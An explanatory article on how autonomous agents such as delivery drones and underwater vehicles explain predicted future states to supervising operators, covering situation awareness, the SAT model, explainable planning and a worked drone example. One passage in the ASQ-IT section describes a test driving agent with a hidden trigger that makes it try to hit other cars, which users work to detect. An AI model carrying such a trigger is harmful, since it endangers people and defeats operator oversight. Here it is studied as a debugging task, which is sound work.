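# How Autonomous Agents Explain Their Predictions of Future States to Human Operators

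## Agents, operators and predictions of future states

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include delivery drones, crewless ships, supply-carrying robots and software that plans convoy routes. Many agents work under an operator, the person who supervises the agent and can approve, redirect or stop it. To choose between actions, an agent has to estimate what each would lead to. This prediction of future states, which includes the agent's own actions and their results, is called its projection. An operator who wants to know what will happen and why is asking for an explanation of the projection. A busy person can seldom read the agent's internal form of it (probabilities, numerical values, perhaps thousands of simulated flights). Research on how to explain projections draws on aviation psychology, the mathematics of planning and explainable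 artificial intelligence.

### The operator's position

Operators who used to do a single task themselves now increasingly supervise machines that do it. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes this shift for drivers, pilots and firefighters. The person moves from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", monitoring one or more automated tasks and stepping in when necessary. One person may supervise many machines, as in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), where a single human monitors and controls a set of semi-autonomous drones.

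*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the operator as often the final authority, especially in military settings. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) adds that US military doctrine makes human supervisors responsible for what autonomous systems bring about, in the sense that they understand the risks and limitations. To carry that responsibility, supervisors need to know what is likely to happen as well as what is happening now, because once a drone's battery is empty, for example, it is too late to approve or stop its actions.

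Sometimes the agent determines when the operator must decide. In the drone swarms described in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025), a probabilistic model ranks the strategies open to a drone. The entropy of that ranking (roughly, how evenly the probability is spread over the strategies) determines whether the drone may adapt alone or must ask a human for permission. An operator who is asked must judge future consequences, and may have little information about them except the drone's account.

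Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, describe part of what an agent's account of its predictions should contain. The agent should be able to state the alternatives it considered while planning, why it picked one, and what it expected from each. In their scenario, a robot reports after its mission, but an operator who can still intervene needs the same information earlier.

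### Situation awareness

The most widely used description of what an operator has to know comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994) defines situation awareness as perceiving the elements of the environment within a volume of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and "the projection of their status in the near future". Each of these three levels builds on the one before. At level 1, for example, a fighter pilot perceives other aircraft and their location and speed. At level 2, the pilot understands that three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place suggest a particular objective. A novice may perceive everything an expert does but understand much less of what it means. At level 3, the pilot projects how the aircraft are likely to attack, which gives the pilot time to choose a response.

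According to Endsley, even the best-trained people make wrong decisions when they misunderstand the situation. Her example is the USS Vincennes, a warship whose crew shot down a commercial airliner and killed everyone aboard. The crew thought the aircraft was hostile, partly because of confusing identification signals. The error was in that belief rather than in the procedure they followed, which was to warn the aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning.

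Projection is also the level that takes a person the most effort. Someone predicting future states has to keep in mind the present and future conditions, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the result. Experts reduce this effort by using mental models, which are internal pictures of how a system behaves. Endsley draws on earlier work for the idea that such a model contains a "transition function", which describes how things change over time. People refine it by comparing their predictions with what happened, and their doubts about it limit their confidence in the prediction. Software agents have a counterpart of this function in explicit mathematical form.

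Endsley expected automation to make it harder for operators to maintain situation awareness, because people who no longer work actively with the information are less likely to keep track of it, and then do badly both at monitoring and at taking over. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) extends the point to AI, stating that people who oversee an AI system need awareness of the system itself, including its projected performance. It also cites a meta-analysis that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count alone doesn't show how often researchers looked for the link and found nothing. A common way to measure awareness is to pause the task and question the operator about current and future states.

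### The SAT model

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned Endsley's levels into a specification for displays. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model also has three levels, but these describe information that the agent's interface supplies, whereas Endsley's describe knowledge in a person's head. The examples in the last column below come from the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule for infantry that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues discuss.

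| Level | Operator's awareness (Endsley) | Information from the agent (SAT) | Robotic mule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception | Current state, goals, intentions, proposed actions | Location, resource levels, present goal |
| 2 | Comprehension | Reasoning, with the constraints and opportunities behind the plan | The main motive for the current action, such as saving time |
| 3 | Projection | Predicted consequences, likelihood of success or failure, uncertainty | Expected resource use and time to the destination |

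Endsley's levels are cumulative, since a person cannot project what they have not understood. The SAT levels are separable. Chen and colleagues give the case of an operator short of time, who may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. A similar freedom to pick appears in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships: there a software component selects what the remote operator gets, from a menu that includes an overview, the rationale, the uncertainty and alternative actions. Leaving out the reasoning saves time, but it also leaves the operator with little means of telling a well-founded projection from a poor one. (In several experiments operators did better with level 3 information on the display.)

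Level 3 is a broad category. Cha and colleagues include in it the projected end state, potential limitations, history of performance, uncertainty and likelihood of error. History of performance is not a prediction, though it bears on how far to believe one. Writers also disagree about where the agent's plan belongs. Chen and colleagues put proposed actions at level 1, while *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) puts planned actions at level 3, with predicted outcomes. Both placements make sense, because the drone's current plan is a fact about the present, but the claim that it will carry out the plan is a forecast.

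The forecast can also go out of date quickly. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the SAT model so that plan, reasoning and projection influence one another, and they illustrate it with a hypothetical vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. Once the vehicle chooses to visit the tree first, it expects to reach the tree but not yet the sign. An obstruction on the way changes the projected outcome. Later, on its way to the sign, the vehicle gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its actual state no longer matches the projected one, so it makes a new plan with new projections. The operator can also intervene at any point to change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the projected outcome. A projection therefore holds only as long as its assumptions do, and one of them is usually that the operator will not intervene.

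SAT specifies what kinds of information a designer should provide, but it includes no method for computing a projection or putting one into words. For the wording, Chen and colleagues point to a system described in *Explaining robot actions* (Chevalier, Lomas and colleagues, 2012), which lets a robot answer questions about its behaviour in ordinary language although its planner works on mathematical representations. When asked why it turned left, the robot can reply that it detected a person at the end of the hallway. A record of what the robot sensed and did is enough to support that reply because it concerns the past, but an answer about the future requires a model that can generate possible future states.

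### A drone example and the notation

The following example and its numbers are invented. A drone with 5 units of charge has to fly 4 legs to deliver a parcel. Each leg uses 1 unit of charge, or 2 in a headwind, and each leg has a 0.1 chance of a headwind, regardless of earlier legs. The drone can fly straight to the customer or first detour to a charger, which takes 3 more steps and leaves 8 units for the same 4 legs. Delivery is worth +10, loss of the drone −40, and each planned step −1.

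The drone always reaches the charger safely. It is lost if a leg needs more charge than the drone has left, so arriving with exactly 0 units still counts as a delivery. The step cost includes every step in the plan, 4 for the direct route and 7 with the detour, even if the drone goes down early.

Planning researchers treat problems like this as Markov decision processes, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both about agents that learn by trial and error, present this standard formulation in similar notation.

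- State, s: the facts about the situation that matter for what comes next. For the drone this is a pair, legs left and charge left, and it starts in s₀ = (4, 5). A successful detour puts it in (4, 8).
- Action, a: something the agent can do in a given state. The drone can fly the next leg or, before the first leg, go to the charger.
- Transition model, P(s′ | s, a): the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. If the drone flies its first leg from (4, 5), it will be in (3, 4) with probability 0.9 and in (3, 3) with probability 0.1.
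- Reward, R(s, a, s′): a number that scores the move from s to s′ by way of a. The +10, the −40 and the −1 are rewards.
- Policy, π(a | s): the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, here the probability of choosing a in state s. "Fly straight there" is one policy for the drone and "charge first" is another.
- Horizon, H: how many steps ahead a projection reaches.

The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. Many treatments multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 so that they count for less, but the drone example does not discount them (γ = 1). The example also assumes that the drone knows its own state exactly. If the charge gauge were faulty, the problem would be partially observable, which is harder to solve and is what real machines usually face.

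The same symbols can describe the operator. In the *Advising Agent* study, each action a is something the human might do, such as intervening with one of the drones or doing nothing.

The word "horizon" has two uses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as the number of decisions in the whole problem, but it can also mean how far ahead a projection reaches, which may be shorter. If the drone's projection reached only two legs ahead on the direct route, it could not include a loss, since even two headwinds in a row would leave 1 unit of charge. The operator would see the drone still in flight at the end of every predicted future, even though a loss could follow soon after. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) calls this reach projection depth, and pairs it with breadth (how many alternative futures the system considers) and revision frequency (how often it updates them). A deep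 projection can still be narrow, for instance if it shows only a single calm flight all the way to the customer.

### What a projection covers

One run of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, is a trajectory, written τ. From a known starting state, its probability under a policy is a product:

Pr(τ) = π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The π factors concern what the agent will do, and the P factors concern what follows. The P factors combine how the environment behaves with how acting in it affects the agent. When the drone flies a leg, the 0.1 describes the weather, while the 2 units of charge describe how flying into a headwind affects this drone. The transition model requires only the combined result, so P(s′ | s, a) does not separate the two.

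Three parts of a prediction are worth keeping separate for an operator: what the world will do, what the agent will do, and what outcome will result. For a delivery drone, the first might be whether there will be a headwind on the third leg, and the second whether the drone will fly straight to its destination or go to the charger. The third is an outcome the operator can recognise, such as the parcel arriving on time, the parcel arriving late, or the drone going down. The National Academies make related distinctions. They list planned actions and predicted outcomes as separate parts of an AI system's predictability, and they distinguish uncertainty about future events from uncertainty about whether a chosen course of action will have the desired result.

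The separation matters because each part can be wrong while the others are right. Suppose the drone's battery has aged and a headwind leg now uses 3 units of charge. The predicted delivery can fail even if the wind forecast is correct and the drone flies the route it announced. An operator who heard only "the parcel will arrive" could not tell which of the three parts to check, and the obvious first check, the weather report, would reveal no error.

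However, the parts are not always independent. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an agent that predicts how its environment may react to each action it could take. For example, another ship may give way or hold its course depending on what the agent's ship does first, so the agent can't forecast the world until its own action is settled. People, including the operator, also react. This complication doesn't arise in the drone example because the chance of a headwind is 0.1 per leg on either route.

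## What operators ask and why a data display does not answer it

When a drone reports that a parcel will arrive, its operator may want to know how likely that is, what could go wrong, or why the drone isn't stopping to charge. Some of the relevant data may already be on a screen, but answering these questions often takes further calculation, which differs from question to question.

### Five questions about the future

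The table below combines several lists from explainable planning (research on how planning software can explain its plans) and from studies of what operators need to know.

| Question | Example for the drone | Information it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Will the parcel arrive? | Outcomes and their probabilities, up to a stated horizon |
| Why? | Why might the drone go down? Why is it flying direct? | The causes of an outcome, or the reasons for an action |
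| What if I do something else? | What if I send it to the charger? | A new projection with the changed action or condition |
| Why not the other action? | Why isn't it charging before it leaves? | A projection for the alternative, and the measure that ranks the two |
| When will it change? | What would make the drone choose the charger? | The assumptions behind the plan, and how far each can shift before the plan or outcome changes |

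A description of the agent's behaviour only partly answers "What will happen?" Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, says operators need to understand, among other things, what an autonomous system will do in the near future and whether it can handle upcoming conditions or they have to intervene. An operator could be told "the drone will fly four more legs" without learning that it might go down on the way. On the direct route, the drone goes down if it meets two headwinds, which happens on about 5% of flights.

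A person who asks "why" may want the cause of an outcome or the reason for an action. *Explaining Agent Behavior* (Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, 2006) divides questions more finely, into seven categories. It describes VISTA, a toolkit that lets users question simulated fighter pilots. Four of the categories cover what led up to an action ("Why did you fire your missile?"), what made it possible ("How were you able to fire the missile?"), the purpose of a goal, and something the user expected that didn't happen. The other three cover plain facts, such as how many missiles are left. No category covers what will happen next, and VISTA accepts questions only about the current moment, although the user can move back and forth through a recorded mission.

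Even a question about a present action can require an answer about the future. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) give the example of a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The planner acts while the load is light because, by the evening peak, demand will be too high for the network to be reconfigured. Fox and colleagues also warn against answers that state the obvious. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of nearly every step in a plan, and people who ask why usually suspect that the system has information they lack.

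To answer "Why not the other action?", an agent has to work out a plan that it rejected or never considered. Fox and colleagues propose that it follow its own plan up to the point where the operator would have acted differently, insert the operator's action, and plan again from the resulting state. The new plan may simply undo that action. For example, a drone sent towards the charger may turn round at once. A rule against returning to the earlier state helps only partly, because the planner can still rejoin its original plan a few steps later. In that case the agent can add up the costs of the steps on which the two plans differ. If the planner can reach only some other goal after the operator's action, or finds no plan at all, the agent can report that as its answer.

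Any such comparison needs a measure, and the operator may use a different one from the planner. One plan may take longer but cost less than another, so which is better depends on the relative value of time and money.

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) sorts explanations by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 explanations cover what a system did or is doing, and level 2 explanations cover why. Level 3 explanations cover what the system will do next. They also answer two kinds of question that are central to the paper, which are what the system would do in other circumstances and what would have to change for the outcome to be different. Unlike the SAT model, which starts from what an agent can report, SAFE-AI starts from the decisions a particular person has to make and adds hypothetical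 cases to level 3.

Sanneman and Shah describe two ways of supporting prediction. In forward simulation, the user changes an input and sees the result, as when an operator asks what would happen if the drone went to the charger. In backward reasoning, the user starts from a desired outcome and looks for conditions that would produce it. An operator who wants a safer direct flight could learn that starting with one more unit of charge would cut the chance of loss from about 5% to 0.4%, because it would then take three headwinds to bring the drone down. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) includes the similar question of what change in the current state would make a problem solvable when a planner finds no plan.

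"When will it change?" can also refer to the plan. Fox and colleagues include two questions that arise during a mission: why the agent needs a new plan now, and why it doesn't. For example, an underwater vehicle may run late because of an unexpected current, and its operator may wonder why it doesn't replan. To answer, the agent needs a record of what its plan depends on. ROSPlan, a planning system for robots, builds this record from the fixed facts that the plan's actions require, such as a connection between two waypoints. If one of these facts changes, the system notifies the planner. The system could also use the record to tell an operator in advance which changes would matter.

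### What people ask when they see a plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched plans in three scenarios. There were 157 "why" questions, 6 "what" questions and 5 "how" questions. The researchers classed 151 of them (about 90%) as contrastive, meaning that the participant was asking why one thing and not another, called the foil. Of these, 75 were about why an action was in the plan at all, 17 about why an action was missing, 35 about why the plan used one action instead of a specific alternative, and 24 about timing or order.

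These proportions probably understate how often operators ask what will happen, because the participants had a complete plan in front of them and knew the model well. Operators' questions also change as they gain experience with a system. Krarup and colleagues describe an automated drilling project in which users first asked general questions about the planner's model, then asked about particular actions as they came to trust it.

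People often leave the foil unspoken. Krarup and colleagues retell a well-known story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, replied, "That's where the money is." His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner may have wanted to know why he robbed anything. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) formalizes the problem. If a user asks only "Why this plan?", every other plan is a foil. If the user asks why a certain action is missing, the foils are all the plans that contain it. A drone asked "Why are you flying direct?" therefore has to guess whether the operator is thinking of the charger, a different route, or staying on the ground.

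### One projection shown four ways

Suppose the delivery drone is about to leave on the direct route. The operator could see or hear its projection in any of these forms:

| Form | What the operator gets | What the operator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state values | 4 legs left, 5 units of charge, 0.1 chance of a headwind per leg | The route, the possible outcomes and their chances |
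| Predictor display | A line to the customer, with charge falling from 5 units to 1 | What happens if there are headwinds |
| Plan display | Fly legs 1 to 4, no charging stop | Whether the plan will work, and why it leaves out the charger |
| Answer to "Why not charge first?" | Charging would remove a 5% risk of losing the drone but take 3 more steps, and the direct route scores slightly better | Whether the scoring matches the operator's priorities |

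Raw values require the most work from the operator. Sanneman and Shah give the example of an engineer who looks after a planetary rover's battery. The engineer may need to know the current charge (level 1), the power required to reach the next site (level 2), and whether the rover can get there and also complete a scientific task (level 3). A very skilled engineer might calculate the level 3 answer from the other information, but the calculation is often too complex to do by hand or in the time available.

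A predictor display does part of this calculation and draws the result. The psychologist Charles Kelley developed early versions for submarines around 1960. A submarine responds slowly to its controls, so an operator who waits to see the effect of each adjustment tends to overcorrect. Kelley's instrument repeatedly ran a model of the vessel much faster than real time and drew the path it would follow. Engineers later applied the idea to remotely controlled robot arms, where a transmission delay keeps the operator from seeing the result of a command right away, and to aircraft navigation displays, which draw a line ahead of the aircraft. A car's reversing camera uses a simple version, with guide lines that bend as the driver turns the steering wheel.

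When a person is steering, the predictor needs an assumption about how that person will use the controls, for example that the controls will stay where they are. An autonomous agent makes its own choices, so the line has to reflect its policy as well as the physics of the vehicle. A single line also shows only one future. For the drone, this would be the flight without headwinds, which has a probability of only 0.66, and the line would not show a loss. A designer could draw many lines, or a band that widens with time, but either would make the screen more crowded.

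A plan display does not show whether the plan will succeed. Cha and colleagues describe IMPACT, an experimental military interface that shows each plan on maps and its projected success in a separate element.

An answer to a question can leave out most of the projection and keep what the operator needs, though choosing which outcomes to mention is a large problem in itself. An answer can also connect an action to its later effects. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that methods designed for single decisions often fail to do this. A common method highlights the inputs that most influenced the choice of an action. For the drone, it might highlight the battery level, but the operator would still not know how flying direct serves the delivery or what the drone predicts will happen in a headwind.

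A display of the chosen plan makes it especially hard to compare that plan with the rejected one, because it shows only the first. In the drone example, a loss (−40) is 50 points worse than a delivery (+10), and the detour to charge lowers the score by 3 points. Charging is therefore worthwhile once the chance of loss on the direct route exceeds 3/50, or 6%. That chance is now about 5.2%, so the drone flies direct, but it would charge first if the chance of a headwind rose from 10% to 11% per leg. The map would show the same line even if the direct route were better by a wide margin.

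The answer also has to relate to what the operator wants. An operator who scored the loss of the drone at −50 instead of −40 would already prefer the charger, because the threshold would be 3/60, or 5%. That operator accepts the prediction but disagrees with the scores, and can discover this only if the answer includes the trade-off between risk and delay.

Taylor and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who already have a data display. Six software testers and six engineers who build agents watched recordings of a simulated pilot intercepting an enemy aircraft. In one recording the pilot flew the mission correctly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in a third it began the intercept too early. Half the participants had a reduced display with altitude, speed, heading and weapons. The other half also had the pilot's goals and clickable explanations. Most participants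 did well when a mistake was visible in the pilot's behaviour. The group with explanations was more consistent at detecting errors overall, and better at describing decisions that were not visible from outside. But the groups were very small, and the fuller display also showed the enemy's range and bearing, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra data.

Unlike an answer, a display is always available, and an operator can check it at a glance without having to think of the right question. A person watching several drones might notice one line starting to bend towards a hill without having thought to ask about hills. Good design can also make relationships in the data easier to see. Cha and colleagues report on a redesigned interface for the petrochemical industry that grouped information by physical equipment, function and task. Operators who used it performed better and diagnosed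 faults better than operators with the existing display.

Reading explanations also takes effort that the operator may need for other work. Sanneman and Shah advise designers to consider both the amount of information in one message (local workload) and the number of messages over a period (global workload). Short answers can still be a burden if forty arrive in an hour. But an explanation may reduce workload if it saves the operator a calculation.

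### Transparency and explainability

Endsley calls the two approaches transparency and explainability. In her 2019 slides, transparency works in real time, covers the operator's situation awareness needs broadly, and is part of the operating interface. Explainability is often backward-looking, focuses on why, and is separate from the system's actions and outputs. SKYbrary's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a summary of a later talk by Endsley, describes display transparency as "current and prospective" and explainable AI as "primarily retrospective and directed at building mental models".

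A National Academies committee makes a similar distinction. It expects operators in fast-moving situations to base their decisions mainly on displays. Explanations would mostly help afterwards, by improving the operators' mental model of the system for next time. When operators have time to review a recommendation before acting, both displays and explanations may affect the decision directly. The committee also records a dissenting view that operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to assess the AI even through a display, and so will need most of the information in training, briefings or post-mission reviews.

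An explanation of a projection has features of both sides of Endsley's distinction. "Charging would remove a 5% risk but take longer" gives a reason, as an explanation does, but it also concerns the future and could affect a decision the operator is about to make. SAFE-AI classifies such statements as level 3 explanations. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but Endsley's distinction is still useful because it draws attention to timing. An operator with ten seconds to decide may have no time to ask a question and read the reply.

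Which information an interface should show continuously and which it should show only on request is an open research question, according to the National Academies. Baier and colleagues also see when to explain as a decision for the agent, which could plan an explanation as it plans any other action. Many systems provide both a display and a way to ask questions, side by side.

### A conversational agent for underwater vehicles

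*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat system for operators of autonomous underwater vehicles. MIRIAM runs beside SeeTrack, a commercial interface that draws the vehicle's predicted path. Operators can type questions such as "What is the battery level of vehicle0?" and follow up with "What about vehicle1?". They can also ask about the estimated time to completion, and ask "why" and "why not" questions about behaviour.

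The reasons come from an expert, who watched videos of missions and said aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it was. The researchers turned this account into a decision tree. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards, for example, the system checks the tree against the mission's status and history to find possible reasons. The vehicle may be surfacing for a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth. The system labels its confidence in each reason as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). Underwater communication is slow and unreliable, so the system often has to answer from incomplete data. It words its answers with fixed templates because customers in the military and the energy industry prefer predictable phrasing.

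This method works with any kind of vehicle software, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. However, the reasons come from the expert's understanding of the vehicle, which may differ from the process that controls it.

The experiment tested three styles of explanation on 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles, with seven people in each group. One group saw every possible reason in detail, and another saw only the most likely reason in detail. The third saw every possible reason in brief, such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix", without the purpose of the fix. All three groups watched the same three videos of missions, each with a chat between an operator and the system, and then rated on a seven-point scale how much the explanations had increased their understanding.

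| Style of explanation | Understanding of what the vehicles were doing | Understanding of how they work |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons, brief | 6.14 | 5.57 |
| All reasons, detailed | 5.57 | 5.05 |
| Likeliest reason only, detailed | 5.19 | 4.81 |

The brief version with all the reasons scored significantly higher than the other two on both questions. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the extra detail was redundant for experts, or even distracting. Novices might well need it. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could say what a vehicle would do next. On the question of how the vehicles work, the group that saw a single reason had the highest score by the last video, so its disadvantage may fade with practice.

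In one of the videos, the operator asks the same question twice, and by the second time new data have made a different reason the most likely. People who had seen all the possible reasons were prepared for this. To those who had seen only one, the system appeared inconsistent, and their ratings fell more. The questions in the study concerned current behaviour, but a drone that reports only its most likely future could surprise its operator in the same way when a headwind arrives.

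### ASQ-IT: asking to see examples

In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), the user describes a situation and the system answers with video clips. The agent is a neural network that has learned to drive a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The user chooses from drop-down menus how the clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, the user can request clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind another car. The menus allow about 30,000 queries.

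The developers had tried free text in pilot studies, but people wrote things like "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" (about another game), which were too vague for a formal search. Menus solved this because each combination corresponds to a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its operators include F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". If s describes the start, e the end, and c the condition that has to stop holding at some point, the query above becomes:

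(s ∧ c) ∧ F ¬c ∧ F G e

To search a library of recorded drives, the system converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a drive frame by frame and signals when it reaches the end of a match. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from that frame to find the beginning. The search reads each recording at most twice. It took about 0.2 seconds in the developers' tests, while converting the formula took much longer.

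In an online study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. After about ten minutes of training, 38 participants matched queries to videos and descriptions in six multiple-choice questions, each with four options. About 90% chose correctly on four of the six questions. Nearly all the errors came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or from misunderstanding or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

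In a smaller study, 13 graduate students had to find what triggered a fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it began trying to hit other cars. The students all watched the same two videos, proposed a trigger, and then used one of two systems to check it. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which automatically selects clips of important moments but does not let users ask questions.

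| Group | Average score before checking (out of 3) | Average score after checking (out of 3) | Exact trigger as final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses and then did worse. Three of its members dropped the correct trigger for a vaguer one, and participants complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed. Participants using ASQ-IT could look for counterexamples. One student asked for clips with the car in lane 2 and above another car, then above another car in any lane, then with only lane 2 specified, and settled on the combination of the two conditions. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their original idea, compared with one of the five others. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, and one of the developers sat with every participant.

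The student who worked through those queries had earlier tried to set the agent a task and see whether it failed. The experimenter had to explain that the system returns only clips that satisfy the query, so a user can't watch the agent try something and fail. The clips also come from existing recordings, which may not include a situation like the present one. An operator of the delivery drone could ask for flights that met a headwind on the first leg and ended in a loss, and would see how such flights go wrong. But every clip would end in a loss, so the operator would not learn that this happens in about 27% of flights with an early headwind. To estimate the chance of a loss for the flight in progress, the drone has to calculate forward from its current state.

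## Predicting by running a model forward

An agent that has a transition model can calculate forward from its current state by simulating its own behaviour. It picks an action with its policy, uses the transition model to get a next state, and repeats these two steps from the new state until it reaches the horizon or the task ends. One such simulated future is a rollout. The agent then sorts the final states into outcomes the operator can recognise, such as "delivered" and "down", and adds up how often each occurs. (Other agents skip the simulation and learn the expected outcomes directly during training.)

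The agent can run the model forward in two ways. It can enumerate, following every possible next state and recording the probability of each, or it can sample, drawing one next state at random according to the model's probabilities and running many rollouts. Enumeration gives exact probabilities if the model is right. Sampling only estimates them, but it still works when there are too many possible futures to list.

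### Solving the drone example

The delivery drone's problem is small enough to enumerate. The table follows the direct flight, with each state written as (legs left, charge left).

| Legs flown | States in flight, with probabilities | Delivered | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 5): 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 4): 0.9; (3, 3): 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 3): 0.81; (2, 2): 0.18; (2, 1): 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 2): 0.729; (1, 1): 0.243; (1, 0): 0.027 | 0 | 0.001 |
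| 4 | None | 0.9477 | 0.0523 |

A flight with one headwind in its first two legs reaches (2, 2) whichever leg the headwind was on. The agent can merge the two cases because the rest of the flight depends only on the current state. A 20-leg route has over a million possible wind sequences, but with merging the agent would never have to track more than 21 in-flight states at once.

A formula gives the same answer. The drone delivers the parcel if it meets at most one headwind, which can come on any of the four legs:

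0.9⁴ + 4(0.1)(0.9³) = 0.6561 + 0.2916 ≈ 0.948

The direct route therefore succeeds at step 4 with probability 0.948. The detour succeeds at step 7 with probability 1, since 8 units last for four legs even if every leg has a headwind. The expected total reward is 0.9477(10) + 0.0523(−40) − 4 = 3.385 for the direct route and 10 − 7 = 3 for the detour, so the drone takes the direct route.

Even a horizon of three legs would be too short for this flight. In the row for three legs flown, state (1, 0) means the drone is still in the air with an empty battery and one leg to go. A projection that stopped after three legs would give a 0.1% chance of loss, although another 2.7% of flights could no longer succeed.

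If the drone sampled instead, it would need many rollouts. With only 20, there is a 34% chance that none of them ends in a loss. With 1,000, the standard error of the estimated loss rate is √(0.0523 × 0.9477 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Charging becomes worthwhile above a 6% chance of loss, and about one batch of 1,000 in eight would give an estimate above 6%. If the drone ran a new batch each time the operator asked, its recommendation could change even though the flight had not. With 10,000 rollouts, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points.

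### Starting from a question

A real situation contains many details, so the agent has to decide which ones to simulate. Snyder, Morse and colleagues (2013) built software-controlled crew members for naval training exercises. In their paper, *Cognitive Projection of Future States by Autonomous Entities*, these agents choose what to simulate based on the question they need to answer. In the paper's example, the question is how an aircraft carrier can cross a finish line without entering a restricted area or coming within firing range of an enemy submarine.

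The projection has four steps:

1. The program selects the ships and aircraft that could affect the answer and gives each one a presumed objective, using rules from human experts. Here it assumes that the submarine is hunting the carrier while trying to avoid detection. It then makes one copy of this simplified world for each course of action.
2. It grades the starting state. A state is good if the carrier has crossed the line, bad if the carrier is in the restricted area or within the submarine's range, and safe otherwise.
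3. It moves everything forward by a fixed amount of time, the submarine before the carrier, and grades the result. It repeats this until the grade changes or the projection reaches a limit, which was 30 minutes in the example.
4. It discards the courses of action that ended badly and picks from the rest in the experts' order of preference.

The program compared six courses of action. Turning 15° or 45° away from the submarine ended badly, as did speeding up. Turning 30° was safe, and so was sending a helicopter to drop either sonar buoys or a torpedo. The experts preferred turning to the other options, so the program chose the 30° turn. An operator would have struggled to guess that a 30° turn works when both a smaller and a larger one fail.

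However, "safe" means only that nothing decisive happened within 30 minutes. The carrier had not yet crossed the line, so the recommendation answers only half of the question. Snyder and colleagues suggest the program could rerun the safe options with a longer time limit. The projection also contains no probabilities, and all six futures depend on the same assumption about the submarine. If the submarine is really heading home, all six could be wrong. An operator who is told to "turn 30°" would need to know about that assumption too.

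### Comparing the agent's policy with the operator's alternative

Fox and colleagues proposed answering "Why not the other action?" by inserting the operator's action into the plan and planning again. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar method that handles a whole alternative policy. In its example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, rather than right until it hits a wall and then up.

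To simulate the alternative, the method changes the agent's action values. An action value Q(s, a), in the standard definition given by Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The method adds a bonus for the actions in the user's question:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

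Q_t holds the agent's learned values, Q_I the bonus, and Q_f the values that drive the foil, which is the alternative policy. The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the current state, by a factor of e^(−(d/σ)²). The simulated agent therefore follows the user's suggestion near the start and gradually returns to its own policy as it moves further away. The designer chooses σ to set how soon this happens. The user sees what this agent would probably do after taking the suggestion, rather than what would happen if it followed the suggestion blindly.

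The method then uses the transition model to simulate both policies for the same number of steps. If the agent has no transition model, it can learn one separately. Trained classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms a person would use, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap". The explanation can list only the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not the alternative.

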